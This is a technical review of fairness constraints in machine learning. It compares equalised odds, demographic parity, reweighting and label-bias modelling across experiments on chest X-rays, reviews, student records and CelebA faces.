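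Whether a model satisfies parity also depends on how common the outcome is in each group. Asiaee and Aryan prove that a model with informative predictions can satisfy parity both before and after a change in prevalence only if the changes in the two groups happen to offset each other. Parikh and colleagues saw this in a test on tabular data. They trained models on data in which the outcome was equally common in both groups, then tested them as prevalence in the two groups diverged. The parity gap rose from 0.02 to 0.19 in models trained for parity, while the gap in error rates stayed small in models trained for equalised odds, at 0.05 before and 0.03 after.

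### When the features cause the label

Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, start from a requirement on individual predictions. Let Z be a factor that shouldn't matter, and let X(z) be the input as it would have been if Z had been z. A model f is *counterfactually invariant* to Z if

f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all z and z′

For the pneumonia model, counterfactual invariance means that a patient's prediction would be the same if the patient had been of the other sex. Nobody can check this directly, because the same patient can't be X-rayed as the other sex. Veitch and colleagues therefore derive patterns that any counterfactually invariant model must show in ordinary data. In anti-causal tasks, the pattern is equalised odds.

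The pattern can change when the features cause the label. For example, suppose a website predicts from a review's text whether readers will vote it helpful, and the prediction should not depend on how positive the review is. Half of all reviews are clear and, independently, half are about books. Book reviews are always positive and the others always negative, and readers vote for any review that is clear or about a book. A model that accepts a review exactly when it is clear accepts half of the positive and half of the negative reviews, so it satisfies demographic parity. But among the reviews that readers found helpful, it accepts half of the positive ones and all of the negative ones, because a review that isn't about a book gets votes only if it is clear. Equalised odds would therefore exclude this model, even though its predictions don't use sentiment.

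Parity is the right criterion here because a common cause, the type of product, links sentiment to votes. If the link came instead from the way someone selected reviews for the dataset, equalised odds would again be the right criterion, provided the link is purely spurious. A developer therefore has to know both which way causation runs and where the link comes from, and may not be able to determine either from the data alone.

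Veitch and colleagues tested this theory by training BERT, a language model, on Amazon reviews with either a parity penalty or an equalised-odds penalty. When the model predicted helpfulness, the parity penalty gave the most stable accuracy as the link between sentiment and votes changed. An unconstrained model did worse than guessing once the link reversed. The equalised-odds penalty worked best in an anti-causal task, predicting from a review's text whether the product was clothing. The parity penalty made those predictions more sensitive to swapping positive and negative adjectives.

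Satisfying the right criterion doesn't guarantee counterfactual invariance. If changing every patient's sex raised half of the scores and lowered the other half by the same amounts, the overall score distributions could still match. Makar and D'Amour avoid this problem by requiring only a constant average loss. They also don't have to define what an X-ray of the same patient with a different sex would look like.

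### Matching within labels or after reweighting

One way to enforce equalised odds is to match the distribution of the network's internal features between women and men, separately for ill and healthy patients. Makar and D'Amour do this with a maximum mean discrepancy penalty.

The alternative is to reweight the patients until sex and disease are unrelated, then compare all women with all men. Each patient's weight is

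(share of patients with this diagnosis × share of patients of this sex) / share of patients with both

For men with pneumonia, this is 0.30 × 0.66 / 0.03 = 6.6.

| | Patients | Weight | Weighted number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women with pneumonia | 270 | 0.38 | 102 |
| Men with pneumonia | 30 | 6.6 | 198 |
| Healthy women | 70 | 3.4 | 238 |
| Healthy men | 630 | 0.73 | 462 |

After weighting, 30% of each sex is ill. A predictor that uses only X* now has the same overall distribution of scores for women and men, so a penalty on differences between these distributions doesn't exclude it. Without weights, the same penalty would enforce demographic parity and exclude the best stable predictor. The weighted comparison is a weaker requirement than equalised odds, because a difference among the ill could offset an opposite difference among the healthy.

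*Causally Motivated Shortcut Removal Using Auxiliary Labels* (Makar, Packer and colleagues, 2022) introduces this method and weights both the prediction loss and the penalty. Weighting the loss would be enough with unlimited data, but with 1,000 patients, the 30 ill men carry a fifth of the total weight, so their individual peculiarities strongly affect the result. By a standard approximation, the weighted data provide about as much information as 400 equally weighted patients. The penalty helps by ruling out models that rely on differences between the sexes, which leaves fewer ways to fit noise.

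In their own test on CheXpert, Makar and colleagues planted a link between sex and pneumonia and averaged the AUROC over five runs.

| Training method | Test data with the same link | Test data without the link |
|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| Reweighting only | 0.86 | 0.69 |
| Matching all women with all men, unweighted | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| Matching within each diagnosis | 0.73 | 0.71 |
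| Reweighting and matching | 0.85 | 0.75 |

Without the link, reweighting alone accounted for a little over half of the improvement over unconstrained training, and matching added the rest. The unconstrained network's poor result on data like its training data is surprising, because under the theory it should have the advantage there. It trained for only ten passes through the data and its results varied widely between runs, so it may have learned the task badly.

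### The CheXpert experiment

Makar and D'Amour then ran a fuller comparison. They used 21,232 X-ray studies from patients with either confirmed pneumonia or no abnormal findings, and set aside 30% for testing. They trained standard DenseNet-121 networks on the skewed mix from the first section, for 50 passes through the data. From the test images they built six sets, in which women made up 10%, 30%, 50%, 70%, 90% or 95% of the patients with pneumonia and men made up the same share of the healthy patients. The share of patients with pneumonia was the same in all six sets.

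The researchers compared unconstrained training, matching women with men within each diagnosis, matching them after reweighting, and matching all women with all men without reweighting, which targets demographic parity. To choose the strength of each penalty, they discarded every setting that left a statistically significant discrepancy on held-out images, then picked the remaining setting with the lowest prediction loss.

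The unconstrained network had the highest AUROC on the training mix, but its performance fell fastest as the link weakened and reversed. Matching within each diagnosis reduced this dependence on sex but did not remove it. Matching after reweighting scored lower than both of these networks on the training mix but higher on the mixes least like the training mix. Its performance was the most stable of the four. The network trained for demographic parity depended on sex in the opposite direction, as the arithmetic above suggests.

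Makar and D'Amour also compared each network's highest and lowest loss across the six mixes. The networks with the smallest violations of equalised odds had the most stable losses. The same was not true of demographic parity. The network trained for parity violated it less than the reweighted network did, but its loss was less stable.

The error bars in this experiment come from resampling the test images 1,000 times, so they don't reflect how much the results would vary if the networks were trained again. Makar and D'Amour list 30 settings and trained 30 networks, so each method's result seems to rest on a single network. Reweighting with matching also did best in the five runs by Makar and colleagues once the link was gone, which gives the result some independent support.

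### Why small batches hurt matching within labels

Both kinds of matching lead to the same predictor in theory, but small batches make the penalty hard to estimate, and Makar and D'Amour used batches of 64. At the training proportions, such a batch contains about 17 ill women but only two ill men, and about one batch in seven has no ill men. Matching within each diagnosis therefore means estimating the distribution for ill men from about two images, while matching after reweighting compares about 22 women with 42 men.

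The reweighted estimate is noisy too, because two ill men supply about 30% of the men's total weight. But Makar and D'Amour found that the discrepancy measured during training predicted the discrepancy on test images better with reweighting. They suggest comparing the discrepancy within labels on validation data with that in training. If it is much larger on validation data, reweighting may be the better method.

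Batch size also mattered when Makar and colleagues trained networks to tell waterbirds from landbirds. At a batch size of 16, reweighting was far more accurate than matching within labels, and matching within labels had more variable AUROCs at every batch size. Matching within labels worked well for Veitch and colleagues, who used batches of 1,024 reviews. The rarest combination of label and sentiment made up about 15% of their data, so a batch contained roughly 150 examples of it.

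### A second shortcut

Reweighting by sex removes only the link between sex and disease. Schrouff and colleagues tested what can happen when the data contain a second misleading link. They trained networks to classify handwritten digits as smaller than five or not, using images with a strip of red or blue noise at the top whose colour was misleadingly linked to the label. Balancing the colours across the labels raised accuracy on data without the link from 72% to 88%, and worst-group accuracy from 38% to 84%. They then added a green cross whose position was linked to both the label and the colour. When they balanced only the colours, accuracy on data without the links was 65% and worst-group accuracy was 56%. Adding a penalty to match the colour groups within each label made the results worse, probably because the network still relied on the cross.

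A chest drain or pacemaker could play the same part in an X-ray. Reweighting can also interfere with a parity penalty when the features cause the label. Schrouff and colleagues showed this by planting a misleading clue in the spelling of common words such as "the" in reviews, then training models to predict from the text whether readers would find a review helpful. Reweighting created a new link between this clue and the useful features of the text, so the penalty removed some of the information the model needed. The researchers therefore advise against combining the two methods by default.

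### When the disease looks different in the two groups

The argument for the best predictor holds only if pneumonia looks alike in women and men. It may look different in a dataset even if the disease is the same. For example, if men tended to see a doctor later, the ill men in the dataset would have more advanced pneumonia. Matching ill women with ill men would then push the network to give a moderately ill woman the same score as a severely ill man. Parikh and colleagues point out that such matching hides a real medical difference, and that the same score no longer means the same severity in both groups.

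They also tested matching on two other CheXpert diagnoses, fluid in the lungs and an enlarged heart, after removing half of the women who had the condition. The test data had the same proportions as the training data, so this experiment tested fairness and accuracy rather than stability.

| | AUROC | Gap in error rates | Gap in calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluid in the lungs, unconstrained | 0.84 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
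| Fluid in the lungs, matching within each diagnosis | 0.83 | 0.02 | 0.07 |
| Enlarged heart, unconstrained | 0.85 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Enlarged heart, matching within each diagnosis | 0.84 | 0.01 | 0.05 |

Calibration is how well predicted risks match actual frequencies. The last column shows how much the average mismatch differs between the sexes. Some loss of calibration is unavoidable when prevalence differs between them. In the pneumonia example, a stable model gives the same risk to a woman and a man with ambiguous images, although the woman is far more likely to be ill in the training data. This loss matters if doctors read the score as a probability.

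### Conditions the experiment did not test

Makar and D'Amour created the link themselves, so they knew it was spurious and which attribute to correct for. In a real collection, part of a link between sex and disease may be stable and useful, and a model that ignores sex would lose that information. They also left out patients with other lung conditions, some of which look like pneumonia, so their networks had an easier task than they would in a hospital. All the images came from one collection.

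Both kinds of matching also need a label for the attribute on the training images, and the method as tested handles only two groups. For more than two, Makar and colleagues suggest comparing every pair, which means ten comparisons for five groups. The training data must also include every combination of group and diagnosis. If 99% of the ill were women and 99% of the healthy were men, each ill man would need a weight of about 70. In Jabbour and colleagues' extreme case, sex and diagnosis were perfectly linked, so two of the four combinations were missing and weighting could not make up for them.

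## Controlled experiments with scarce, biased or inconsistent data

Makar and D'Amour introduced a single spurious correlation into a fairly large collection of X-rays. Other researchers have introduced different faults, such as missing examples, wrong labels or wrongly recorded groups, and measured how much a domain rule or fairness constraint compensates for them.

### Rules for scarce and noisy measurements

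To help networks learn from few and unreliable measurements, Muralidhar, Islam and colleagues, in *Incorporating Prior Domain Knowledge into Deep Neural Networks*, added two kinds of domain rule to the training loss. They call the result a domain-adapted neural network. The first rule gives the range, from l to u, in which the answer normally lies. A prediction ŷ outside that range adds a penalty of

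max(0, l − ŷ) + max(0, ŷ − u)

The second is a monotonicity rule, which compares pairs of cases. More oxygen dissolves in water at higher pressure, so if the network predicts 7.0 units at one pressure and 6.5 at a higher one, at the same temperature and salinity, the penalty is 0.5.

One task was to learn an artificial function of two inputs. The other was to predict oxygen solubility from temperature, salinity and pressure readings taken in the North Atlantic, although the researchers calculated the solubility from a known formula. They compared each network with one of the same design trained without the rule. They first varied the share of the training data from 10% to 50%, then varied the share of corrupted records over the same range. The test data were always clean. The table gives the average reduction in error. Validation data are the examples the researchers used to decide which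 version of a network to keep.

| Rule and task | Validation data | Reduction in error, varying the amount of data | Reduction in error, varying the corruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range, artificial function | Noisy | 23% | 15% |
| Monotonicity, artificial function | Noisy | 28% | 33% |
| Monotonicity, artificial function | Clean | 18% | 43% |
| Monotonicity, oxygen | Noisy | 4% | 7% |
| Monotonicity, oxygen | Clean | 11% | 13% |

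The averages combine results that differed by data size. On the artificial function with clean validation data, the monotonicity rule did not improve results with 10% of the training data, the smallest amount. With noisy validation data, it already helped considerably at about 20%, and adding data beyond 30% made little difference to the network with the rule. The range rule reduced the error to 25 with about 40% of the data, a level the ordinary network did not reach even with 50%. On the oxygen task with clean validation data, the gain rose from 8% when a tenth of the records were corrupt to 17% when half were.

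Oxygen solubility also falls as temperature and salinity rise, so the researchers tested networks with one, two and three rules, with 20% of the records corrupted. Every network with rules had a lower error than the network without any, and the one with all three had the lowest.

The corruption in these experiments suited the rules. For monotonicity, the researchers swapped the recorded values of two cases so that their order was wrong, which is exactly the error the rule penalizes. An instrument that always read 10% too high would preserve the order, so the rule could not correct its readings. For the range rule, they set the limits at one standard deviation either side of the mean of clean values. If the values follow a bell curve, these limits exclude about a third of correct answers, yet no value in the test set lay outside them. They also seem to have chosen the penalty's weight by comparing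 errors on the test set. In every test of scarcity, 30% or 50% of the records were corrupt, so the tests don't show what a rule adds when data are few but accurate.

Claes and colleagues, whose method steers a model's average response towards a known curve, tested it on scarce data in 2026. They generated 300, 150 or 50 training examples from a formula with ten inputs, five of which had no effect, and added only random noise. Each network also had a validation set of the same size, so the smallest setting used 100 labelled examples in all. A rule giving the shape of two inputs' joint effect lowered the error at every size. With 50 training examples, a rule with unknown parameters that was checked against the network at evenly spaced points did better than a rule with exact parameters that was checked only at the training points. With so little data, covering the gaps between training points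 seems to matter more than knowing the rule's exact parameters.

Constraints may improve accuracy less on larger real datasets. *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning* (Vallon, Overman and colleagues, 2025) used records of 85,432 men treated for prostate cancer to predict ten-year survival. Without constraints, the models predicted better survival at some later cancer stages than at earlier ones. The researchers asked clinicians which features should push the prediction in only one direction, and imposed the answers as monotonicity constraints. This removed the implausible predictions without reducing performance, much as Wang and Gupta's constraint did on the bar exam data.

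### A program for how labels became biased

The rules above describe the quantity that the model predicts. A domain rule can instead describe how the recorded label came to differ from the true one. Adriaensen, Van Praet and colleagues (2025), in *ProbLog4Fairness*, write such rules in ProbLog, a programming language in which facts and rules can have probabilities. In their loan example, bias leads a lender to refuse 21% of the applicants from poor neighbourhoods who could repay, and random mistakes reverse some of the recorded decisions. With shorter names and an invented mistake rate of 5%, the program is:

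```
h(X) :: can_repay(X).
0.21 :: bias(X) :- poor_area(X).
approved(X) :- can_repay(X), not bias(X).
0.05 :: mistake(X).
recorded_yes(X) :- approved(X), not mistake(X).
recorded_yes(X) :- not approved(X), mistake(X).
```

The number before "::" is a probability, ":-" means "if" and a comma means "and". In the first line, h is a neural network that estimates the probability that applicant X can repay.

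Suppose Mary lives in a poor area and the network gives her an 80% chance of being able to repay. The program then calculates:

- the chance that the lender approves her: 0.8 × 0.79 = 0.63
- the chance that the record shows an approval: 0.63 × 0.95 + 0.37 × 0.05 = 0.62

If the record shows a refusal, the training loss is −ln(1 − 0.62), or about 0.96. Training lowers this loss by reducing the network's estimate for Mary, but only about half as strongly as it would for an applicant from a richer area with the same 80% estimate. The refusal is weaker evidence against Mary because bias could explain it. By Bayes' rule, there is still a 50% chance that she could repay, compared with 17% for the other applicant.

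Among many applicants like Mary, 62% of the records show an approval. A network trained directly on the records would learn to predict 62%. When the program connects the network's output to the records, a network estimate of 80% fits the records best. After training, the developer can use the network without the program.

### Label, measurement and historical bias

Adriaensen and colleagues tested the method on synthetic datasets of 10,000 people, half of them in the disadvantaged group, with three kinds of bias. Label bias, as in the loan program, changes some of the group's positive labels to negative. Measurement bias distorts the inputs. For example, the number of days worked in the past three years understates the job stability of women who took maternity leave. Historical bias has changed people's actual circumstances. Those with fewer job opportunities have lower incomes and really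 do default more often.

For measurement bias, the program averages the network's predictions over the possible true inputs. If a job is recorded as unstable but the record has a 30% chance of being wrong, and the network would predict 0.9 for a stable job and 0.5 for an unstable one, the result is 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.62. For historical bias, the researchers trained the network normally and applied the same kind of program only when making predictions.

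When given the correct bias rates, the method nearly matched a network trained on unbiased data in both accuracy and the gap between groups, for all three kinds of bias. Three alternatives (leaving out the sensitive attribute, changing labels before training and correcting the finished model) generally closed the gap but were less accurate. When the groups' true outcomes differed, the method preserved that difference, which the alternatives removed. The researchers did not compare the method with a fairness constraint imposed during training.

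For historical bias, "accuracy" instead means agreement with the outcomes people would have had in a world without discrimination. A lender that used these predictions today would lend to some people who are likely to default. That policy may be justified, but the experiment can't show this.

These tests also gave the method ideal conditions, because the data and the program contained the same kind of bias at the same rate. In *Targeted Approaches Against Discrimination*, Lenders (2024) warns that developers who simulate data may build in the assumptions behind their own method and so get unrealistically good results.

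### Where the bias rate comes from

The bias rate of 21% in the loan program has to come from outside the biased records. For people like Mary, each of the following combinations produces the same 62% of recorded approvals:

| Assumed bias rate | Share of applicants who can repay |
|---|---|
| 0% | 63% |
| 10% | 70% |
| 21% | 80% |
| 30% | 90% |
| 37% | 100% |

If training could adjust the bias rate as well as the network, nothing would favor one row over another, and training could end at the first, in which the network reproduces the lender's bias. Adriaensen and colleagues therefore do not learn the two together. They take the rate either from prior knowledge, such as a study of lending decisions, or from a small sample with both true and recorded labels.

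They calculate that 184 people are enough to estimate the rate to within 10 percentage points with 95% confidence, but all 184 must belong to the disadvantaged group and have a positive true label. If half the population belongs to the group and half of its members are positive, a random sample would need about 740 people. Halving the margin to 5 points would require four times as many. A lender would also have to grant loans to people it would normally refuse.

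The researchers then trained networks that assumed wrong rates of label bias, using synthetic data whose true rate was 30%. Accuracy was highest when the assumed rate was right, but small errors made little difference. This is probably because a wrong rate mainly affects people near the cut-off. In the table, Mary gets the same decision in every row if the cut-off is 50%. But if applicants with certain features have a true chance of 55% and the developer assumes 10% bias instead of 21%, the network's estimate for them falls to 48%, and the lender refuses them.

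### Students and primed annotators

Tests with real human bias are rare because they require both a biased and a true label for the same people. Lenders and Calders (2022), in *A New Benchmarking Dataset for Fair ML*, built such a dataset from records of 856 school students. They treat the exam result as the true label because every student, unlike a rejected job applicant, had a chance to show what they could do.

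For the biased labels, volunteers ranked students and predicted their grades from short profiles. Each volunteer saw eight students. The profiles gave eight characteristics, such as study time and alcohol consumption, and a first name that revealed the student's sex. Some volunteers first saw material suggesting that boys do worse at school. In the version that Lenders used for experiments, the bottom two students in each set of eight count as failing and the top two as passing, while the other four keep their exam results.

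| | Girls | Boys |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the exam | 361 | 346 |
| Passed, but have the biased label "fail" | 54 (15%) | 105 (30%) |
| Failed the exam | 67 | 82 |
| Failed, but have the biased label "pass" | 17 (25%) | 7 (9%) |

The volunteers' errors were not random within each sex. Of the 184 boys who studied for less than two hours, 66 (36%) passed the exam but have the label "fail", compared with 16% of the other boys. Blum and Stangl's theorem and a ProbLog program with one bias rate per sex both assume that errors within a group are unrelated to people's other features.

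Even so, such a program worked fairly well. On the true labels, Adriaensen and colleagues' method had a higher F1 score than the alternatives, and it came close to the real gap between boys and girls. It fell further short of training on true labels than it had with synthetic data, probably because the volunteers had biases that the program left out. Simpler programs did better than the full one. One assumed that no failing student had the label "pass", and another that the labels of one sex were correct. Only 149 students had failed, so the full program's estimates of how often failing students were labelled "pass" were probably poor. The researchers calculated all the rates from the exam results, which a school with only the volunteers' judgements would not have.

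Fairness constraints did less well on these students. Lenders used the reductions method to train models on the biased labels under a demographic parity constraint, then tested them against the exam results. The constraint narrowed the gap between boys' and girls' predicted pass rates, but the models were less accurate than unconstrained ones. Lenders calls this a form of window dressing, because boys and girls receive positive predictions at more equal rates, but those predictions don't necessarily go to the students who deserve them. A second training-time method had acceptable accuracy but left a relatively large gap.

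This result doesn't contradict Sharma and Deshpande's proof that demographic parity can recover the best possible classifier from mislabelled data, because the proof assumes random mislabelling within a group and unlimited data, and this dataset has neither. The reductions method's results also depended heavily on the type of classifier, and this is only one small dataset, so the experiment is weak evidence against parity constraints in general. It does show that random label flips are an easier test than labels biased by human prejudice.

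### Inconsistent labels in CelebA

CelebA is a collection of celebrity photographs with labels for 40 attributes, many of them subjective. Annotators were inconsistent about whether a mouth was "slightly open", and other researchers later cleaned the labels for this attribute. A network trained on the cleaned labels had an F1 score about 10% higher than one trained on the original labels.

Adriaensen and colleagues found that the labelling errors correlated with three other attributes: smiling, blurry images and high cheekbones. They wrote programs in which the error rate depended on one of these attributes, or on all three in turn, and used them to train networks on the original labels. The programs achieved part of the possible improvement, and the one with all three attributes did much better than any with just one.

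The error rates here also come from the cleaned labels. Unlike the clinicians' scores in Jabbour and colleagues' study, these labels give each photograph a single right answer, so the experiment concerns mistakes, not genuine disagreement.

### Errors in the sensitive attribute

Fairness constraints also depend on correct group labels. In the invented hospital from the first section, the model flags 44% of women and 24% of men, a gap of 20 percentage points. If the records give the wrong sex for a random 10% of patients, the rates appear to be 42% and 26%, a gap of 16 points. If 30% are wrong, the gap appears to be 8 points. A constraint with a tolerance of 5 points would then allow a true gap of up to 12.5 points.

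The effect is worse for small groups. If a group makes up 5% of the population and 10% of all group labels are wrong, only about a third of the people recorded as members belong to it. The measured gap is then less than a third of the true one.

Experiments with flipped group labels show the same pattern. *FairSplit* (2026) introduces a training method that uses group labels to make a network's predictions fairer. On CelebA photographs, the demographic-parity gap was 53 points with unconstrained training and 28 points with the method when 10% of the group labels were wrong. When 30% were wrong, the gap was again 53 points, although the arithmetic above suggests that some signal should remain. The method worked better with missing group labels than with wrong ones, so developers may do better to leave out labels they doubt.

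Methods designed to handle wrong group labels may help. *Preserving AUC Fairness in Learning with Noisy Protected Groups* (2025) aims for a model that ranks positive cases above negative ones equally well in every group. As the share of wrong group labels rose, existing methods moved further from this goal, while a method that allows for the errors stayed closest to it throughout. The paper also tests the method on deepfake detection, where group labels are doubtful because nobody can verify the sex or race of a generated face.

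A simpler fairness constraint can sometimes do as well as a newer method. *Fairness in multi-class multi-group classification problems via contextial coherent risk measures* (2026) describes an experiment on the Adult census data in which 20% of the training records listed the wrong sex and the test records were correct. Over 100 runs, the paper's new method and an older constraint on the covariance between group and prediction did not differ significantly on either fairness measure.

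All these experiments flip group labels at random, but real errors are often not random. If clerks misrecorded race more often for applicants they refused a loan, the measured gap could be too large or too small, and a constraint could push the model in the wrong direction.

### A model pretrained on causal data

TabPFN is a network for tabular data that its developers trained once on millions of synthetic datasets, each generated by a model of causes and effects. Given labelled examples from a new task, it predicts the remaining cases without further training. If this pretraining made the network more likely to use causal patterns, it might avoid shortcuts without anyone imposing a constraint or naming a feature to ignore.

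Liu, Khalil and Goel (2026) tested this in *Causal Pre-training Under the Fairness Lens* by adding an artificial feature to four datasets. The feature averaged 1 for positive cases and 0 for negative ones in the training data, but −1 for positive cases in the test data. The table shows accuracy after this reversal.

| | Heart disease | Bank customers | Adult (income) | Law School |
|---|---|---|---|---|
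| TabPFN | 87% | 97% | 75% | 21% |
| Random forest | 68% | 94% | 77% | 56% |
| Small neural network | 54% | 93% | 74% | 23% |
| Logistic regression | 49% | 90% | 74% | 19% |

TabPFN was far more robust than the other models on the heart data and slightly better on the bank data. On the Adult data, it did no better than predicting a low income for everyone. On the Law School data, its performance collapsed, which Liu and colleagues attribute to extreme imbalances in the dataset.

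The design of the test probably explains much of the difference between datasets. The artificial feature still averaged 0 for negative cases, so a model that relied on it would mistake positive cases for negative ones and get most negative cases right. This would lower accuracy only slightly on Adult, where about three-quarters of people have a low income, but greatly on Law School, where most students pass the bar exam. The heart data are therefore the best evidence for TabPFN, but the paper lists only 303 patients and describes training subsets of 500 in another experiment. If patients appear more than once, some may be in both the training and test data, which would inflate the accuracy.

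In the other experiment, Liu and colleagues removed 70% of a particular subgroup, such as women with high cholesterol, from the training data. TabPFN remained accurate but was not consistently fairer than simpler models. On Law School, its violation of equalised odds was 0.33, compared with 0.23 for a random forest. They conclude that causal pretraining helps against spurious correlations but can't make up for people missing from the training data.

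### Choosing a remedy for an unknown fault

In nearly all these experiments, the researchers knew what was wrong with the data and tested a remedy suited to it. Such experiments can show that a remedy works when its assumptions hold, and how quickly it fails as the fault gets worse. They can't show whether a developer would recognise the fault in real data, where several kinds of bias may occur together.

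A fairness correction can do harm if it is chosen for the wrong kind of bias. In *No evaluation without fair representation*, Legast, Calders and Fouss (2026) introduced different kinds of bias into student records that originally showed little difference between the sexes, then tested the resulting models on the original records. One correction, which changes training labels until both groups have equal shares of positives, generally helped when the labels were wrong. It made models much less fair when weaker members of the disadvantaged group were missing from the data, because their absence had already raised the group's share of positives and the correction can only change labels in that group's favour. Reweighting worked well for missing people and less well for wrong labels.

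Legast and colleagues tested corrections made before or after training and deliberately left out training-time constraints. They cite earlier work showing that a constraint can lead a model to select the weakest members of a disadvantaged group instead of better-qualified ones. Their findings about diagnosing faults in the data still matter for constraints, because Blum and Stangl's results for equalised odds also depend on the kind of fault.

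Biased test data can lead a developer to choose the wrong correction. In the experiments with deliberately introduced wrong labels, the two corrections that did best on the true labels scored poorly on the biased ones, while others scored well on the biased labels but lost much accuracy on the true ones. Adriaensen and colleagues saw the same reversal with the 856 students, where the competing methods appeared better than theirs on the volunteers' labels. The small clean sample that ProbLog4Fairness needs to estimate its bias rate would therefore also help developers using any other method compare their finished models.

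## Tests of whether constraints hold on new data in large networks

A fairness penalty makes the training program reduce a measured gap between groups, so it can only work if the training data show a gap. An over-parameterised network can fit every training label, and it then makes no training errors in any group. Take the 300 patients with pneumonia from the first section, 270 women and 30 men, and suppose that a small and a large network miss ill patients at these rates:

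| | Ill women missed | Ill men missed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, training data | 27 of 270 (10%) | 15 of 30 (50%) | 40 points |
| Large network, training data | 0 of 270 | 0 of 30 | 0 points |
| Large network, new patients | 10% | 50% | 40 points |

An equal opportunity penalty pushes the small network to find more of the ill men. For the large network, the penalty is zero whatever its weight, possibly because the network has memorised individual details of the 30 men's images. Penalties on equalised odds or differences in loss also vanish. MinDiff's penalty, which compares the groups' scores among people with the same label, vanishes because every ill patient in the training data scores close to 1.

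Demographic parity is an exception, as Veldanda, Brugere and colleagues (2022) point out in *Fairness via In-Processing in the Over-parameterized Regime*. A network that fits every label flags 79% of the 340 women and 4.5% of the 660 men, so the parity gap stays at 75 points. Penalties on internal features need not vanish either, because the features of ill women and ill men can differ even when the network diagnoses them all correctly. This may be one reason Makar and D'Amour's penalties still had an effect in a large network.

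### Penalties on chest X-rays and faces

Cherepanova, Nanda and colleagues (2021) tested several constraints on large networks in *Technical Challenges for Training Fair Neural Networks*. They trained a DenseNet-121 to detect five conditions in CheXpert, using 80% of 223,413 images for training and the rest for validation. They also had 234 test images labelled by radiologists. The table gives the difference between men's and women's AUROC, averaged over the five conditions.

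| Training method | Training | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 0.002 | 0.007 | 0.047 |
| Penalty on difference in loss | 0.003 | 0.005 | 0.028 |
| Equalised-odds penalty | 0.002 | 0.007 | 0.087 |
| Demographic-parity penalty | 0.004 | 0.011 | 0.076 |
| Minimising the worse-off sex's loss | 0.052 | 0.008 | 0.049 |

The training gap was tiny even without a penalty. Two of the penalties widened the gap on the test images, but this is weak evidence of harm because the 234 images include few patients of each sex with any one condition. The roughly 44,700 validation images provide better evidence, and the penalties hardly changed the gap on them. AUROC measures only how well a model ranks patients, so these results don't show whether the penalties equalised the error rates or selection rates they targeted.

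The loss penalty appeared to succeed for one condition, consolidation, in which fluid or other material fills part of the lung. It reduced the gap between the sexes on the test images from 0.088 to 0.016, but the differences between age groups grew. Cherepanova and colleagues call this *fairness gerrymandering*. A constraint on sex compares only the average for each sex, so the recognition rate could be 80% for both sexes even if it were 95% for younger women and 65% for older ones.

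They found a similar problem in face recognition, where standard networks identified men more accurately than women. One remedy trained the network to separate women's faces from each other by a wider margin. On new photographs of people from the training set, this cut the accuracy gap from 6.3 to 1.4 percentage points. On photographs of 1,000 people outside the training set, the gap rose from 4.2 to 8.1 points, mainly because accuracy for women fell from 90.7% to 85.7%. On a separate collection with race labels, accuracy fell by 4.6 points for Asian faces, which the standard network already recognised least well, and by 2.6 points for Indian faces.

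Using an adversary to remove gender from the network's features did not help women either. The adversary's accuracy at predicting gender fell from 97% to about chance. When training altered the features of men's faces, the accuracy gap between men and women narrowed from 4.6 to 1.8 points, but accuracy fell from 94.1% to 87.7% for men and from 89.5% to 85.9% for women. The gap widened to 8.4 points when training altered the features of women's faces instead.

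### Penalties on held-out data

If the training gap vanishes because the network has memorised the training labels, a developer could calculate the penalty on other images instead. Cherepanova and colleagues tried this with the CheXpert validation set. The average gap on the test images was 0.047 with unconstrained training, 0.054 with the parity penalty, 0.062 with the loss penalty and 0.091 with the equalised-odds penalty. The gaps on the validation images also rose slightly, from 0.007 to between 0.008 and 0.010, although the penalties were calculated on those images.

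Cherepanova and colleagues suggest two explanations. The network may overfit the penalty to the validation images, and the penalties may be poor substitutes for the AUROC gap. The second explanation better fits the rise in the gap on the validation images, because a network that had overfitted a good substitute would have a smaller gap there. In either case, a developer who uses a second set of images to reduce the gap during training needs a third set to measure the gap that remains.

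### MinDiff as networks grow

Veldanda and colleagues tested how MinDiff's effect changes with network size. One task was to detect blond hair in the CelebA photographs, where only 6% of blond people are men. Unconstrained networks missed blond hair far more often in men than in women.

For a small network, the strongest MinDiff penalty reduced this gap from 48.8 to 37.1 percentage points and raised the overall error from 4.7% to 5.5%. For the largest network, the gap fell only from 42.5 to 41.6 points, well within the variation between runs, while the error rose from 5.0% to 5.4%. A large network's training loss and training gap both reached zero after about 20,000 of the 48,000 training steps, so MinDiff had no gap left to reduce. The pattern was the same on Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs pasted onto backgrounds of land or water.

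The researchers then added *regularisation*, which discourages a network from fitting its training data too closely. They tried three main forms:

- Weight decay penalises large parameter values.
- Early stopping ends training when the error on validation data starts to rise.
- Flooding sets a minimum for the training loss, such as 0.1. Whenever the loss drops below this level, the program reverses direction and raises it, so the network keeps making some errors and the gap remains visible.

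The table shows the test error of the largest CelebA network. To compare methods at a similar level of fairness, the researchers also chose separate cut-offs for men and women that limited the gap to 10 points on validation data.

| Training method | Test error |
|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 5.76% |
| MinDiff | 6.07% |
| MinDiff with mild weight decay | 5.08% |
| MinDiff with early stopping | 4.70% |
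| MinDiff with flooding | 4.67% |

Regularisation might have lowered the error without MinDiff, and the table doesn't include that case. But other results suggest that MinDiff contributed. With early stopping, raising the weight of the MinDiff penalty from 0.5 to 1.5 lowered the error from 5.45% to 4.70%. Without early stopping, the same change raised the error from 5.88% to 6.07%.

No form of regularisation was best in every case. Flooding helped only a little on Waterbirds, where early stopping and weight decay worked better. On CelebA, strong weight decay raised the largest network's error to 6.57%. A developer therefore has to try several settings and needs enough validation data to tell which works best.

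### Refitting only the last layer

Letting the constraint change only a few parameters is a more direct way to prevent memorisation. In *Last-Layer Fairness Fine-tuning is Simple and Effective for Neural Networks*, Mao, Deng and colleagues (2023) trained a network normally, then froze everything except the last layer, which turns the network's features into a prediction. They trained a new last layer with a fairness penalty on a balanced set of 6,276 CelebA images, with equal numbers of blond and non-blond men and women.

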